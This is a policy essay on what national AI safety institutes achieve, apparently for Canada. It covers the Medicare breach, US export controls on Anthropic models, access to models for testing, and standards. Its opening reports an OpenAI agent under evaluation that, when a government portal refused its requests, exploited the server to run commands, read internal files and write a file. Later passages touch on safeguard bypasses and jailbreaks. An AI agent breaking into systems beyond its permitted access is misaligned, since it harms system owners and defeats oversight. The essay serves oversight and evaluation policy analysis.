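In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching Australian medical spending during an evaluation. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. Even so, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

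The government's emails, which a minister later tabled in parliament, show who dealt with it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

- *By 12 August*: OpenAI's security team records the incident internally.
- *10 September*: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody reads the email until the next afternoon.
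- *15 September*: Services Australia confirms the flaw, the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, learns of it, and the portal goes offline.
- *19 September*: A member of the responsible minister's staff asks whether anyone has involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replies that nobody has, because the first effort went into verifying and fixing the problem.

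The staff member suggested briefing the institute the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". So in the first serious AI incident on an Australian government system, the institute became involved nine days after the notification, partly because leaving it out would have looked bad. Its general manager contacted the security chief that day, but the portal had been offline since the 15th.

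Better preparation would have helped the institute respond, but it could hardly have prevented the breach. The agent was running in OpenAI's internal tests without a public model's usual safeguards, so even an agreement to test OpenAI's products before release would probably have come too late. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He also said that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had misbehaved.

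Canada's most painful case was the mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. It emerged afterwards that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year and had not told the police. Federal ministers called the company's representatives to Ottawa to explain and pressed for changes to its rules on reporting dangerous users. The case involved no misbehaving agent, and no evaluation of a model would have revealed the problem. OpenAI had already spotted the account, and how a company should respond after that is a question for lawmakers and the police.

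The third case came late in the year, when attackers using AI hit an online system that Canada uses for export controls. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, Global News reported. Days later, on 3 December, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the institute to research AI-enabled attacks, the security of AI agents and tools that detect threats earlier.

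That sequence is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. A research grant usually takes longer than a few days to arrange, and Solomon announced this one at a cybersecurity conference, where he would have needed an announcement anyway. He declined to give details of the investigation, so it is not known which AI system the attackers used or whether the institute had any part in the response. If they used an open-weight model, testing could not have removed their access to it. The grant does show that after an attack the government saw its institute as a source of cyber research, which is closer to protection than research on dialect bias.

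### Whether another agency would do it better

In all three cases, bodies other than the safety institute were responsible for the urgent work. Cyber agencies find and fix security flaws in government systems. Privacy and consumer regulators can fine a company or order it to change its product, while most institutes can do neither. Canada's strategy relies on new laws for deepfakes, chatbots and children's data, and assigns the institute risk tracking, research and evaluation. A government with C$50 million to spend on protecting its citizens from foreign AI could reasonably give the money to these agencies and regulators and ask each to hire a few specialists.

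There is still a good case for a single team. Few people can draw out a model's worst behaviour or tell an AI grader's mistake from a real pass, and separate privacy, consumer and banking regulators would compete for them and duplicate each other's work. During the Medicare affair, Australian officials had to judge OpenAI's statement that its agent had touched no patient records. Services Australia could search its own logs, but people who understand how agents act could have told it what to look for. A standing institute can keep that expertise available if other agencies know to call it.

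A cyber agency could host such a team, and is probably the better home for work on attacks against government systems, but it would be a worse home for the rest of the work. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its methods secret, whereas a school board choosing a chatbot needs a report it can read. An intelligence agency would also have little interest in whether a model gives decent medical information in Québec French. France links its cybersecurity agency with existing state laboratories, which may suit a country that already has strong state laboratories.

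The French institute has published the most useful advice, which is that evaluators with limited money should establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step before they test anything. UK AISI includes this advice in its account of the Seoul meeting. By that standard the institutes did poorly in the Medicare case, because officials made the main decisions, to confirm the flaw and take the portal down, without the institute. The joint tests on agents would do better if they led a ministry to delay a purchase or limit what an agent may open, though there is no public example of that yet.

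Australia's government seems to have concluded that advice was not enough. A rapid review after the breach made 18 recommendations, and ministers accepted them all. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that they plan to make incident reporting compulsory and create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties and run its own evaluations of models. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that the rules include compulsory evaluation of open models. It is unclear how the regulator and the institute will divide this work. If the regulator takes over the testing, Australia will no longer rely on a separate advisory body to do it.

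### Whether trust raises adoption

These cases weaken the protective argument but do not refute it. The economic argument, that an institute would easily repay its cost, depends on the institute's work making people trust AI more, and on people who trust it more then using it. Nobody has measured either link well.

The strategy's own figures cast doubt on the second link, at least for firms. It reports that 78 per cent of businesses that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. Since 88 per cent of Canadian firms do not use AI, those businesses make up about 69 per cent of all firms. If every other firm adopted AI, the rate would reach only about 31 per cent, roughly half the target. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls this "a translation problem" and proposes practical, sector-specific products to solve it. This is sensible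 but has little to do with an AI safety institute.

A firm's survey answer may hide some distrust. A clinic that worries about errors may say it has no use for AI, but might see a use if it thought errors were rare. So 31 per cent is not a strict upper limit, but the target would depend on trust only if the survey missed a great deal of distrust.

Comparisons with other countries do not support the argument either. The strategy puts AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms at about 8 per cent in Canada, 26 per cent in Germany and between 29 and 42 per cent in the leading Nordic countries. Germany hardly has an institute, and no Nordic country belongs to the Network in its own right, so AI safety institutes can hardly explain the higher adoption there. The Canadian institute may be too young to have had an effect.

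Adoption may also increase trust. When the Prime Minister of Canada launched the strategy, his office warned that slow adoption risks undermining public trust, whereas the strategy itself puts trust before adoption. People often come to trust a tool by using it. If that is the main effect, training and useful products would raise both trust and adoption, and evaluations would matter mostly because they prevent accidents that destroy trust.

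The Medicare breach might have tested that last idea, but Australian opinion of AI was already poor before the breach became public. In an August survey, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A better test would give some people or firms a government evaluation of a product to read, give others nothing, and check a few months later who is using the product. It would be cheap compared with the sums in Canada's strategy, and there is little sign that any government has tried it.

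Such an experiment could embarrass its sponsor. A manager who reads that one agent handled 46 per cent of its test tasks safely and another 23 per cent may well decide to wait. That would be good for the firm's customers but would set back a minister with an adoption target, and an honest institute's findings will have this effect fairly often while models remain unreliable. Defenders of the trust argument can reply that firms which adopt too early and have bad experiences will stay away for longer. They may be right, but then the benefit arrives years later and depends on the institute being free to publish bad news about products the government wants people to buy. Canada's planned certification programme will face this problem first, because buyers would learn nothing from a label that every popular product earns.

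## Being able to test foreign models for oneself

A safety label is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a government that cannot run those tests has to rely on results from the developer or another government. Supporters of national institutes argue that it should not have to depend on either.

A developer knows far more about its model than any customer does. It has seen how the model behaved in unpublished tests and which attacks on the safeguards worked. It also wants to sell the model, and if it would call the model safe whether or not that was true, a buyer learns nothing from its assurance. Economists call this problem information asymmetry. It hurts honest developers too, because a buyer who cannot tell a careful company from a careless one has no reason to pay the careful one more.

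Britain and the United States know more about frontier models than other governments, but they don't have to share what they know. Details of how a model helps an attacker are sensitive, and developers may require testers to keep them confidential. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, the American government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. Allies may see some of the results, but Washington sets the terms.

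On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. A Canadian hospital that used Fable needed to know who was right, but the Canadian government had little evidence of its own to offer. The British institute was better placed to judge, because it had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

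Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry sees a 10 per cent chance that a chatbot will leak patient records, at a cost of C$50 million. A test that catches 80 per cent of such flaws would save 0.1 × 0.8 × C$50 million = C$4 million on average, so it would be well worth buying for C$1 million. But if a British report has already revealed 70 per cent of what the test would find, the test would save only 0.3 × C$4 million = C$1.2 million, barely more than it costs. The argument for national testing therefore depends on how much other testers miss or do not share.

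### What a tester needs

Skilled staff are the scarcest input. The British institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and CEPA says this also helped it win the companies' trust. Software is less of an obstacle because the institute publishes its testing platform, Inspect, for anyone to use.

A national tester may also know things that no company does. A developer can check whether its model finds flaws in common software, but it does not know which old control system runs a particular dam, or which criminal group has been probing it. CEPA gives this as a reason for governments to take part in testing. It is a good reason, but cyber or intelligence agencies usually hold this information, so the safety institute would have to get it from them.

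Then the tester needs the model, and how much it can learn depends on the form in which the developer provides it.

With an ordinary account, a tester can measure what the public gets, such as how often a jailbreak works or how good the answers are in Korean, but can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or only declines to. Fable is an extreme case. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its skill at hacking, but Fable's safeguards divert potentially dangerous questions to less capable models. A tester who asked Fable to write an attack program might therefore measure a different model. The questions also pass through the company's servers, so testers can't include secrets in them.

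**An interface with the safeguards removed or reduced** shows what the model can do if the safeguards fail. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that American government testers get models in this form and can work in classified settings. Comparing test results from this interface with those from an ordinary account shows how much the safeguards contribute. If a model completes 60 per cent of attack tasks without them and 3 per cent with them, they stop 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The developer still controls the computers running the model, however, and can change the model or end the access.

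An institute that has a model's weights, also called its parameters, can run the model on its own computers. It can then keep its test questions secret, repeat a test on exactly the same version a year later, study what happens inside the model, and train it further to see how easily its safety training can be removed. A model the size of SK Telecom's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, fills about 519 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Running it takes several AI chips working together.

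US law can also block access to weights more clearly than other kinds of access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner a controlled model's weights probably counts as releasing technology under US export rules, but sending them a chatbot's reply probably does not.

### Who gets access

The US centre and the British institute get far more access to models than the others. The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in 2024, covered access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. The British institute has pre-release access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic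 and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

The table sets the British terms beside those of five states without a frontier developer.

| State | With OpenAI | With Anthropic | First access to Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Models before release | Models before release | The AI Security Institute, April 2026 |
| Japan | Cooperation agreement with the institute | Early access and technical information for the institute | The government and some banks, June 2026 |
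| South Korea | Agreement with the institute, June 2026, on methods and benchmarks | Agreement with the science ministry, June 2026, on cyber risks and Korean-language safety | The internet security agency and several companies, June 2026 |
| Australia | No institute agreement by mid-June 2026 | Agreement on shared findings and joint evaluations | Security agencies, June 2026 |
| Canada | No institute agreement by mid-June 2026 | None known | The cyber centre, June 2026 |
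| Singapore | No institute agreement by mid-June 2026 | None known | Not known |

The gaps in the OpenAI column are based on a claim by South Korea's science ministry. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that Korea was the fourth country whose institute had signed with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. It is unclear whether Google gives models to any of the five before release.

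Agreements between institutes and developers vary widely. Under its deal with OpenAI, the Korean institute will exchange evaluation methods with the company and develop tests that suit the Korean language and society, but the terms do not include early access to models. Australia's deal goes further, since Anthropic promises to share what it learns about new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations. Anthropic says the deal mirrors its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where institutes have had early access, but it does not list early access among the Australian terms. Australia can probably expect some early access, though with less certainty than Britain.

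The last column of the table counts most against the idea that an institute is the way to get access. Mythos Preview was the model governments most wanted in 2026, and only Britain is known to have received it through its safety institute. In Canada, South Korea and Australia, which also had institutes, access went to security agencies.

### The Mythos episode

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company limited it to about 50 organisations, which could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems under Project Glasswing. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that could judge the model's safety. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

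Other governments had to ask for access to Anthropic's model. In Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*, a Korean lawmaker, Lee Haemin, complains that Britain had got access through its institute while Korea had no access. Korea also had an institute, so having one was not enough. In May, Digital Today named two obstacles: the White House opposed a larger programme, and Anthropic had no agreement with the Korean government. Japan took the matter up with Washington. Kyodo News' *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports that the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told her during a visit in May that access would come within two weeks.

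Canada did not yet have the model when its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic that a meeting with Anthropic had left him confident in the government's safety measures. He cited the Canadian institute and the cyber centre.

The main events of the summer were:

- *2 June*: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Solomon confirms that Canada has access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which belongs to the country's signals intelligence agency.
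- *About 9 June*: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public.
- *12 June*: The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the newest version of the restricted model. The company says it can't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice and turns both models off for everyone.
- *26 June*: The department lets certain trusted partners have Mythos 5 again. Anthropic says they are American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.
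- *30 June*: The department lifts the controls on both models. Fable returns to the public from 1 July.

Amazon prompted the order by reporting that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but after working with Amazon and the government, it concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

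The order's legal basis was new and shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department used a letter telling one company that it needed a licence. The letter cited two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export.

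A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal objections matter little to an ally that loses access overnight and has to wait for an American court.

Whether allies lost access to Mythos Preview is less clear than most accounts suggest. The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models would not be affected. Katayama said at first that the rights of the Japanese government and some financial institutions had not changed, according to Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026). But Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the order had halted Korean participation,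 and Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported that Australian agencies had still not regained Mythos in early July. The Korean organisations had received credentials but had not started using the model, Herald Business reported. When BetaKit asked whether the Canadian cyber centre had its access back, a spokesperson said only that Canada was still part of Glasswing, according to *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The foreign partners may have been due to move from the preview to Mythos 5, which would explain why accounts differ, but this is a guess.

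Governments drew different conclusions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He also said that information was still flowing well between Ottawa and Washington (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). Katayama called on the United States to explain itself. The Australian Signals Directorate stressed its long cooperation with the Americans. South Korea's government discussed its response in a group led by the National Security Office.

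The safety institutes were more openly worried. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that their delegates met in Seoul in July and called for earlier access to relevant American information before any similar action. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the Korean institute, told Yoo that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

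Carney's conclusion was about supply, and a testing institute would not have kept Fable available in Canada. The law professor Michael Geist addresses that problem more directly by proposing that Canada use trade talks to secure access. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed* (2026), he argues that Canada should seek a legal assurance that its firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, a place ahead of other allies in the queue. But when Washington lifted the controls, it reserved the right to bring them back.

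Diversifying suppliers creates work for testers. A government that wants to be able to switch suppliers in a week has to know beforehand what each alternative can do and how it fails. If one of the alternatives comes from China, the government may not want to rely on the seller's assessment or an American one.

### Models that need no permission

Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. An institute that has downloaded one can test it with secret questions, and no developer or foreign ministry can end its access. American export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, as the essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An institute without any agreements can therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier.

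For some purposes, testing open-weight models once they are released is soon enough. A ministry deciding how to protect hospitals over the next three years needs to know what attackers will have, and many attackers will prefer a model that no company can switch off. If an open-weight model can break into a hospital's network, the danger is permanent, and a government learns more useful information from testing that model than from reading about a closed one that only 200 organisations may use.

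Testing open models isn't enough for everything. The four-month lag is an average, and it may be longer in a particular skill such as hacking. Most people also use closed services, and an institute can't test those services' safeguards on an open model. Testing an open model before its release still requires the developer's permission.

The main objection is that if a state can test a foreign model without permission, the British and American institutes can too. The US centre has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A Korean or Singaporean team that ran the same tests would mostly get the same results. It might still want to run them, because the American government competes with China in AI and has an interest in how Chinese models look. A third country can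 check the American results by repeating only a sample of the tests.

### What the smaller institutes have found

To justify its own laboratory, a small institute should occasionally find something that the larger ones have not. The British institute has set a high standard. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5, any of which could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

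It is hard to find a public case in which the Canadian, Japanese, Korean, Singaporean or Australian institute led a developer to change a model before release. Unreported cases may exist, since developers and testers often keep such findings confidential. But the British institute has similar confidentiality obligations and still reports its successes, so there are probably few.

The smaller institutes' findings concern language and everyday use. The best example is the Korean result in the Network's joint language exercise, where 98 of the 127 attacks whose outcome depended on the language worked only in Korean. If the language made no difference, each of the 127 would have an even chance of working only in Korean, so the expected number would be about 64, with a standard deviation of √127 / 2 ≈ 5.6. The actual figure is about six standard deviations higher, far more than chance would produce.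 This calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the attacks as independent, and attacks that share a template are not. Even so, the gap is probably real, and a British team working in English would not have seen it.

Singapore's work is the other exception. It had already red-teamed a frontier model by 2024, when several other institutes existed only on paper, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Its later tests with Korea examined whether agents leak data in routine office work, a question that a laboratory worried about biological weapons may never study.

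None of this testing required early access to a closed model. Institutes can produce their published results on language and office agents with ordinary accounts and open weights, so their agreements with developers matter less to them than the publicity suggests. The claim that a state must test frontier models before release to protect itself is much less well supported, because Britain is the only state without a frontier developer that has shown publicly what it does with such access.

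### One institute for everybody

If most of the costs are fixed and the best test matters most, governments could share one laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent laboratory costs C$30 million a year to keep open and C$1 million for each model it tests. Eight governments that each run their own laboratory and test the same ten models in a year would spend 8 × (30 + 10) = C$320 million. One joint laboratory would cost C$40 million, or C$5 million per government.

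A joint institute would also be easier for developers to negotiate with. A developer with little reason to prepare a special version of its model for Australia alone might do so for eight governments at once. In 2024, some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. This evidence is anecdotal, but if better work does attract more access, eight governments that divide a small pool of experts among themselves will each get less. CEPA adds that competing national standards would subject companies to inconsistent tests, and argues that London is the best place for independent review for now.

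One argument for national institutes over a single joint laboratory is that a second team can catch mistakes the first one misses. Suppose the laboratory misses 20 per cent of serious flaws and a weaker national team misses 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. But a small institute that runs London's tasks on London's software will mostly miss the same flaws as London. A joint laboratory could also employ two separate teams. Even if that doubled its price to C$80 million, it would cost a quarter as much as eight institutes.

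Trust is a more serious obstacle, because the country that hosts a joint laboratory can hold back findings or set priorities that suit itself. The founding agreement could give members a right to see the results, which would be more than Canada has now, but it could not exempt the laboratory from an American export order. The order of 12 June covered organisations incorporated outside the United States, so a joint laboratory in London would have lost access to Fable on the same evening as everyone else.

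Governments also won't give a shared laboratory their most sensitive knowledge, such as which systems are weakest. They need people at home who can understand its reports, ask for a test it has not run and tell a minister when a result does not apply. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA he doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. His view carries some weight because he might be expected to favour the British institute.

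So far, governments have chosen to cooperate without pooling their institutes. Australia and Canada signed an agreement between their institutes in March 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). In July, Canada and Korea promised to exchange information on risks, methods and tools. Because each government keeps its own institute, such agreements are easy to sign but save little money.

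It would be better for countries to pool the expensive work on closed frontier models, with each keeping a small team for open-weight models and its own languages and public services. Britain is the obvious host for the pooled work, but it already has the staff, the agreements and the developers' trust, and it would have to give other governments a say over all three in return for a contribution it may not need.

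## Influence over rules and standards

Even a government that relied on the UK for expensive testing would have an interest in how the UK did it. Someone has to decide what counts as a serious flaw, which languages a model must handle safely and how much a developer must publish about its tests. These choices can later become rules for everyone who sells or uses AI. Supporters of national institutes argue that technical work gives a state a say in these choices, and that a state without testers will end up following other countries' rules.

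*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes the most ambitious case for this view. It argues that AI systems are opaque and will stay so, and that regulators can't inspect a model to see what it will do. They therefore rely on certificates, outside audits and compliance procedures, and authority passes from the engineers who know the model to whoever runs the checks. The United States and China also cannot verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable third country could broker between them. That country would not need a frontier developer, and might be more credible without one.

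A safety institute can also give a state a more modest form of influence, over how standards are drafted. Standards committees start from a draft, usually written by people who have run the tests. If only English-speaking engineers take part, the standard will probably call for tests in English.

### From a test to a rule

A test can turn into a rule in four steps. Take the Korean institute's comparison of attacks in two languages:

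1. *Method*: The institute runs the same attacks on a model in Korean and in English, and counts those that work in only one of them.
2. *Shared practice*: Other institutes repeat the comparison in their own languages and agree on how to score it.
3. *Technical standard*: A body such as the International Organization for Standardization publishes the method. Nobody has to follow it yet.
4. *Condition of sale or legal duty*: A ministry refuses to buy a chatbot that fails the test, or a law refers to the standard.

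A test adopted into standards and regulation can spread to countries where its inventors have no vote. World Trade Organization rules generally oblige governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU's Official Journal lists. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose AI models, according to Schwab and colleagues, so there is still room to influence one. The EU's code of practice for these models is detailed but binds only the companies that sign it, and a 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to extend it to the rest.

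It is hard to find an AI safety institute test that has gone through all four steps. The closest case is from METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models and has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The AI Office can fine developers, so METR's methods may affect what a company has to do. This supports the claim that technical skill brings influence, but METR is a private organisation that no middle power funds as its institute.

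### What the Network has agreed

The institutes' joint work has reached the second step on some basic points. Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus the following February, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check their results for errors, for example by reading transcripts, report each evaluation separately, estimate the uncertainty and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

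Few researchers would object to any of these points. The one about languages is the most likely sign of the smaller members' influence, because it matches what Singapore's joint exercises had already found, and a group of only American and British testers might not have given it a separate heading. This is an inference from the timing, since the Network has not published who proposed each point.

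The American account gives a different impression of who shaped the text. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says the consensus reflects many of the US centre's ongoing efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It also says the centre takes part to further practices that "reflect American values" and will keep advocating for US interests. The Network's first best-practice document, which members completed around the time of their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, builds most notably on NIST's guidance. A Canadian official who worked on that document was therefore helping to revise a largely American approach, which is some influence but much less than writing the rules.

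The smaller states had more room on the questions that the San Diego meeting left open. There were five:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, which is an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short?
- Which details should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
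- How should they test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it?

By July, France's institute had written a paper on priorities, Canada's on sharing and Singapore's on whole systems. Three of the five questions therefore went to states without a frontier developer, and UK AISI, which coordinates the Network in 2026, publicised their answers. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, but says evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons and the details of successful jailbreaks. If later standards for test reports follow the Canadian paper, that will be a real example of influence.

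The Network's guidance so far is for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test other people's models. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep logs. UK AISI's summary of it does not mention any score at which a model should fail. A developer could follow every recommendation and still release a dangerous model. The guidance is only a few months old, and there is little sign yet that any regulator or public buyer requires evaluators to follow it.

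### Singapore, Japan and Canada on their own

Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022, before the country had an AI safety institute. In 2023 it worked with NIST to match the toolkit's requirements to the American framework for managing AI risk, so that a company could use work on one for the other. Schwab and colleagues say AI Verify is one of the very few toolkits from the governments they studied that name specific technical attacks. It also contains the only provision they found outside the EU on assessing, before release, whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Using AI Verify is voluntary. Singapore has suggested a baseline set of compulsory safety tests and an accreditation scheme, but has not introduced either.

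The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, is closer to the brokerage that *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes. Singapore's government convened researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, including some from leading laboratories, and they agreed on a list of research problems in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Getting Americans and Chinese to agree on a text was an achievement, and Singapore was probably better placed to do it than either of their governments. But the list places no obligations on companies, and it is hard to trace any standard or law to it. Singapore needed a good conference and the trust of both sides to get this agreement, but it did not need a testing laboratory.

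Japan's most successful attempt also came before its institute. As 2023 chair of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, Japan launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, this was the first multilateral text to define its scope by what AI systems can do. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in their sample have since joined a group of supporters called the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, and some large developers now publish reports on how they apply the code. The Hiroshima Process therefore has more adopters than the other attempts here. Japan's institute opened in February 2024, about four months after the code appeared, so it can't have written the code. It can usefully help companies and other governments apply it, but only after the main decisions have been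 made.

Canada funds standards work separately from its safety institute. The 2021 federal budget set aside C$8.6 million over five years for AI standards, and the Standards Council of Canada represented the country in the international committees that write them years before the institute existed. An institute can make the delegates better informed, which may matter a lot in a committee where most members have never tested a frontier model. Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

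### What governments have put into their rules

In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI, using original texts and checking their findings with local experts. They left out the United States and China, and also excluded defence and national security. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 85 of those provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

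The provisions fall into four areas, and in each of them the rules stop short of the point where they would have much effect:

| Area | What exists | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in sixteen jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
| Evaluating and verifying AI | 136 provisions in sixteen jurisdictions | Only six are in binding law |
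| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, of which 127 prohibit something | 56 per cent of the prohibitions give no indication of who would notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Only three set both a deadline and a penalty |

An institute should have most influence over evaluation, but evaluation has one of the lowest shares of binding law. Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions are binding, about 4 per cent, which is a fifth of the rate for all provisions. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring any tests. Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one, so either one or two jurisdictions have such a duty.

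The non-binding provisions are also undemanding. Ninety of the 136 allow or expect organisations to assess themselves, and only thirty provide for an independent tester. Most name a kind of test but not the benchmark or the result that would count as failure. The Network's guidance has the same gap, so the institutes have no pass mark for governments to adopt.

The jurisdictions take four broad approaches to evaluation. The EU puts a legal duty on the developer. In Britain, Japan and Canada, public bodies do the testing and companies take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish methods for others to use. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on authorities that already had power over those who must comply, such as purchasing departments and bank supervisors. A Canadian finding about a foreign model has no legal consequence, because the institute cannot act on it and no other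 Canadian body is required to.

Governments also tend to build testing capacity before they make testing mandatory. Thirty of the evaluation provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, and twenty-three create institutes, toolkits or test programmes without requiring anyone to undergo a test. Schwab and colleagues see this order in Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU.

A government could sensibly learn how to test AI before deciding what to require. It might also fund an institute as a cheap alternative to regulation. In either case, the country would at first have an institute without regulation, but Canada currently looks more like the second case. The Canadian expert did not expect a general AI law, and said this was because the government prioritises commercialising AI. Canada also does not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose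 AI, although it has an institute that could receive the reports.

The EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions with the strongest duties, did not develop them through an institute's work. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and has promised to fund more evaluation capacity by 2027. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and the country's AI law dates from January 2025, too soon for the institute's findings to have shaped it much. The two sets of rules also suggest how standards can diverge without agreed science. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, while Korea requires 10^26 and two further conditions, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not Korea's.

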